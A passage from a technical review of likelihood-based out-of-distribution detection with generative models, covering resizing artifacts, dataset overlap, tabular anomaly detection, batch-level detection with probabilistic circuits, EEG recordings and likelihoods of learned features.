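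Resizing also explains a disagreement between earlier papers. Papers by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Kirichenko and colleagues found that the likelihood detects faces poorly, while a 2021 paper by Morningstar and colleagues found that it detects them well. Bergamin and colleagues got similarly poor detection with bilinear interpolation and similarly good detection with nearest-pixel interpolation. An AUROC for CelebA is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how the images were shrunk.

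### Datasets that share content

For some pairs of datasets, it isn't clear which images a perfect detector should reject. ImageNet32 and CIFAR-10 both contain photographs of dogs, ships and trucks. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 could label an ImageNet32 truck correctly, so rejecting that image would discard a correct label. The classifier would always mislabel an ImageNet32 piano, because CIFAR-10 has no piano class. The benchmark counts both images as out-of-distribution, even though rejecting the truck could do harm and rejecting the piano could not.

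Overlap also limits the AUROC that any detector can reach. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the supposedly unfamiliar images follows exactly the same distribution as the familiar ones. No statistic can do better than chance on those, so

$$\text{AUROC} \;\le\; \tfrac12\pi + (1-\pi) \;=\; 1-\tfrac{\pi}{2}.$$

With 30% overlap the ceiling is 0.85. Montazeran and Köthe's 0.9996 for a Glow trained on ImageNet32 and tested on CIFAR-10 would require an overlap of less than 0.1%, which is another reason to suspect that the detector responds to how the files were produced. A trace of the resizing would make the images out-of-distribution in the statistical sense, but detecting it would be of little use to someone who wants to know whether to trust a classifier on them.

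### Rows of a table

Outside images, the likelihood paradox seems to be rare. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested the plain likelihood on all 47 tabular datasets of ADBench, a public collection for anomaly detection. Each example is a row of usually fewer than 100 features. They trained a flow called NICE on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. NICE's volume term is the same for every input, so only the latent term affects the ranking.

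The flow had an average AUROC of 0.858, while the best of the 13 other detectors reached 0.836. It ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on 6%. It also beat the typicality test, which researchers had designed to repair the likelihood. The absolute numbers are somewhat optimistic because Kim and colleagues chose the flow's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, but they did the same for the other detectors.

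They report no case of the paradox under an unusual definition, which counts a failure only if most rivals beat the likelihood and even the *smallest* of the winning margins is large. A single rival that barely wins is then enough to rule a failure out. On the dataset "yeast", the flow's AUROC was 0.465, below chance, and seven rivals beat it, one of them by 0.0002. The conclusion doesn't really depend on this loophole, because no rival beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset. Simply counting low AUROCs is also convincing, since the flow scored below 0.5 on one dataset of 47 and below 0.6 on five.

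Kim and colleagues offer two explanations, of which the first is dimension. A simplified case shows how it works. Let an input have $d$ independent features, let familiar data have a log-density that is higher by $\delta$ per feature on average, and let each feature's log-density have standard deviation $s$. The difference between a familiar and an unfamiliar input then has mean $d\delta$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2d}$, so

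$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\sqrt{\frac d2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If $\delta$ is negative, say $-0.1s$, the AUROC is 0.38 with 20 features and 0.00004 with 3,072. The same slight disadvantage per feature is a nuisance in a small table and a complete reversal in an image.

To test this on images, Kim and colleagues reduced the images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained a RealNVP on those. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Reducing the dimension moves both results towards 0.5, as the formula predicts, but the reversal remains with 30 components. Dimension therefore affects how severe the paradox is but doesn't explain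 why $\delta$ is negative.

The second explanation is that tabular features depend less on one another than pixels do. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the data vary) by its number of features. The ratio is at most 0.02 for four image datasets and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tabular examples. They also point out that the ratio was below 0.5 for 82% of the 28 tabular datasets where the flow did not rank first or second. This supports the explanation only if the share is lower among the other 19 tabular datasets, which the comparison leaves out.

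### One input or a whole batch

A detector that judges a large batch can detect differences too small to show in any single input, including those caused by the model's own errors. If the model's average for some statistic is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the error amounts to 0.3 standard errors in a batch of 10 and 3.2 in a batch of 1,000. The detector then flags the larger batch as out-of-distribution even when its data come from the training distribution.

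Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A probabilistic circuit is a generative model built as a network in which every node is a probability distribution over some or all of the variables. Each input node describes one variable, product nodes multiply distributions over separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same group. The top node gives the ordinary likelihood.

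Their detector, Hierarchical Likelihood Distance (HLD), uses the inner nodes too. It works as follows:

1. For each input, collect the likelihoods at a chosen set of nodes in a vector $L(x)$.
2. Average this vector over the $T$ inputs in the batch.
3. Measure the distance $\Delta$ from that average to the vector's expected value $\mu$ under the circuit.
4. Flag the batch if $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold.

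For batches that really come from the circuit,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{T},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $L(x)$. In circuits with a suitable structure one can compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ exactly, so setting the threshold takes no held-out data. A flow or a diffusion model offers no such shortcut.

Bhumika K and colleagues trained each circuit on one class of a dataset and treated the other classes as unfamiliar. The table gives averages over five tabular datasets, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate. Each cell shows the share of unfamiliar batches flagged, then the share of familiar batches flagged. The kernel test uses the maximum mean discrepancy between the batch and samples from the circuit.

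| Batch size | HLD | Kernel test | Likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 / 0.037 | 0.028 / 0.023 | 0.090 / 0.047 | 0.119 / 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.716 / 0.065 | 0.681 / 0.071 | 0.276 / 0.054 | 0.352 / 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.987 / 0.086 | 0.979 / 0.166 | 0.542 / 0.070 | 0.608 / 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 0.178 | 1.000 / 0.807 | 0.774 / 0.446 | 0.851 / 0.753 |

HLD doesn't work on single inputs, because it flags familiar and unfamiliar ones equally often. With batches of 100, it flags nearly all unfamiliar batches, while the likelihood still misses almost half. With batches of 1,000, every method flags far more than the intended 5% of familiar batches. HLD's false alarm rate stayed between 6% and 7% on batches sampled from the circuit itself, so the excess comes from the circuit's imperfect fit. The excess grows on harder data. HLD flagged 18% of familiar batches of 1,000 when MNIST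 digits were shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and 82% at the full 28 by 28.

HLD's lead over the kernel test needs checking. Bhumika K and colleagues state that they use input and sum nodes, but their comparison of node types gives this combination a detection rate of 0.369, not 0.716, for batches of 10 averaged over the tabular datasets. If 0.369 is the correct figure for HLD, the kernel test would be well ahead. They also gave the rival methods only as many samples from the circuit as there were inputs in the batch. Drawing more would have taken little computation and made those tests less noisy.

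### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested detectors on two hospital datasets, TUAB (more than 2,300 people) and CAUEEG (1,122 people). They cut the recordings into two-second segments with 19 channels and 100 measurements per second, so each segment has 3,800 values, about as many as a small colour image. Neighbouring values also depend strongly on one another. If the explanation for tabular data is right, the paradox should therefore reappear in EEG data.

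Bomatter and Gouk trained a continuous flow on ordinary segments, then altered the test segments in ways that happen in practice, such as using the wrong sampling rate, mixing up channels or changing the reference electrode. The table gives AUROCs on TUAB for the last setting of each alteration, followed by averages over all 15 settings.

| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
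| Sampling rate doubled | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Bipolar reference | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Slow waves removed (below 8 Hz) | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Fast waves removed (above 15 Hz) | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Average, TUAB | 0.522 | 0.693 | 0.709 | 0.903 |
| Average, CAUEEG | 0.507 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.911 |

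Removing fast waves smooths the signal, and the smoothed version has a higher likelihood than the original in 98% of pairs. Completely flat segments have the highest likelihood, as blank images do. Training on more data made the likelihood worse at detecting signals whose sampling rate had been doubled.

DoSE, or density of states estimation, is Morningstar and colleagues' method from 2021. It computes several statistics $T_j$ for familiar inputs, estimates a smooth one-dimensional density $\hat q_j$ for each, and adds up how unusual a new input's values are:

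$$S(x) = -\sum_j \log \hat q_j\big(T_j(x)\big).$$

For a flow, DoSE uses the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term as its statistics. The first is the sum of the other two, so the three aren't independent, but checking them all catches inputs whose unusual latent and volume terms cancel in the total. For VAEs it uses five statistics, including the KL term and the entropy of the encoder's distribution. When Bergamin and colleagues compared DoSE with their own combination of score and typicality on eight pairings of model and dataset, each method did better on four.

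SITN, the test for structure in the latent noise, comes from the same research group as the benchmark, so its first-place ranking should be checked independently. On CAUEEG, DoSE beats SITN for all three changes of reference electrode, the two strongest channel shuffles and the strongest removal of fast waves.

The benchmark includes no gradient statistic of a generative model. Its only method that uses gradients is ODIN, which shifts the input slightly along a classifier's gradient before measuring the classifier's confidence. ODIN's AUROC on TUAB ranged from 0.377 to 0.757 and was mostly close to 0.5.

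Bomatter and Gouk also encountered overlapping datasets. DoSE and SITN barely separated CAUEEG from TUAB when trained on TUAB (AUROC below 0.55), but reached 0.703 and 0.740 when trained on CAUEEG. This would be expected if CAUEEG's patients resemble a subset of TUAB's. By the ceiling for overlapping data, an AUROC of 0.740 means at most 52% of TUAB's segments can follow CAUEEG's distribution.

They therefore recommend judging a detector by how much it helps a classifier. On TUAB, a network that labels recordings as normal or abnormal was right 80.5% of the time. When an equal number of segments at the doubled sampling rate were mixed in, accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the altered segments. Rejecting inputs with SITN, at a threshold meant to discard 1% of familiar segments, removed about half the data and brought accuracy back to 80.7%. Rejecting inputs on which the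 network was unsure raised it only to 69.3%. On familiar data, however, the network's confidence predicted its mistakes and SITN's statistic mostly did not. Rejecting inputs with both methods gave an accuracy of 84.1%.

### Likelihood on learned features

Another response to the paradox is to compute the likelihood of an image's features instead of its pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector of features, and train a diffusion model on those vectors. They then compute the likelihood with the probability-flow equation, as usual. They argue that the problem is using likelihood in pixel space, rather than a flaw in likelihood itself.

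*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) tested the same idea with features from a ResNet-18 classifier. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.064 for Kamkari and colleagues' diffusion model on pixels. For CIFAR-100 it reached 0.865, where pixel likelihoods are close to chance. The table gives averages over several unfamiliar datasets, and all four methods use features from the same type of encoder.

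| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Its latent term alone | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Simple Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

The good results may be due to the encoder. The ResNet-18 learned from class labels, which the pixel models never had, and a nearest-neighbour search on its features does better than the likelihood in every column without using a generative model.

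The choice of density model still makes some difference. On CIFAR-10 features, a simple Gaussian performs far worse than the diffusion model. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the Gaussian outperforms the diffusion model, whose likelihood is barely better than guessing on near-OOD data. Järve and colleagues suspect their network was too small for 200 classes.

Bishop's rule implicitly assumes that unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. Järve and colleagues suggest that some change of coordinates can always make them so. Le Lan and Dinh's construction turns nearly any distribution into a uniform one, but applying it here requires knowing the distribution of the unfamiliar data in advance.

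Kim and colleagues' results on ten further ADBench datasets suggest that good features matter more than low correlation. These datasets consist of image or text embeddings, which are feature vectors from pretrained networks. The flow reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the CIFAR-10 embeddings and 0.584 on the SVHN embeddings, although the two have similar ratios of intrinsic dimension to number of features (0.045 and 0.035). Both ratios are much closer to those of raw images than to those of the tabular examples.

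Five of the ten datasets are text. For these, the flow models the likelihood of a text's embedding, not the probability that a language model assigns to its words. The AUROC was 0.759 for news articles, 0.697 for Yelp reviews, 0.655 for newsgroup posts, 0.619 for Amazon reviews and 0.501 for IMDb film reviews. The flow scored higher than all six competing deep methods on the first four. On the film reviews, the best competing method reached only 0.540, so the embeddings probably contain little that separates normal reviews from anomalous ones.
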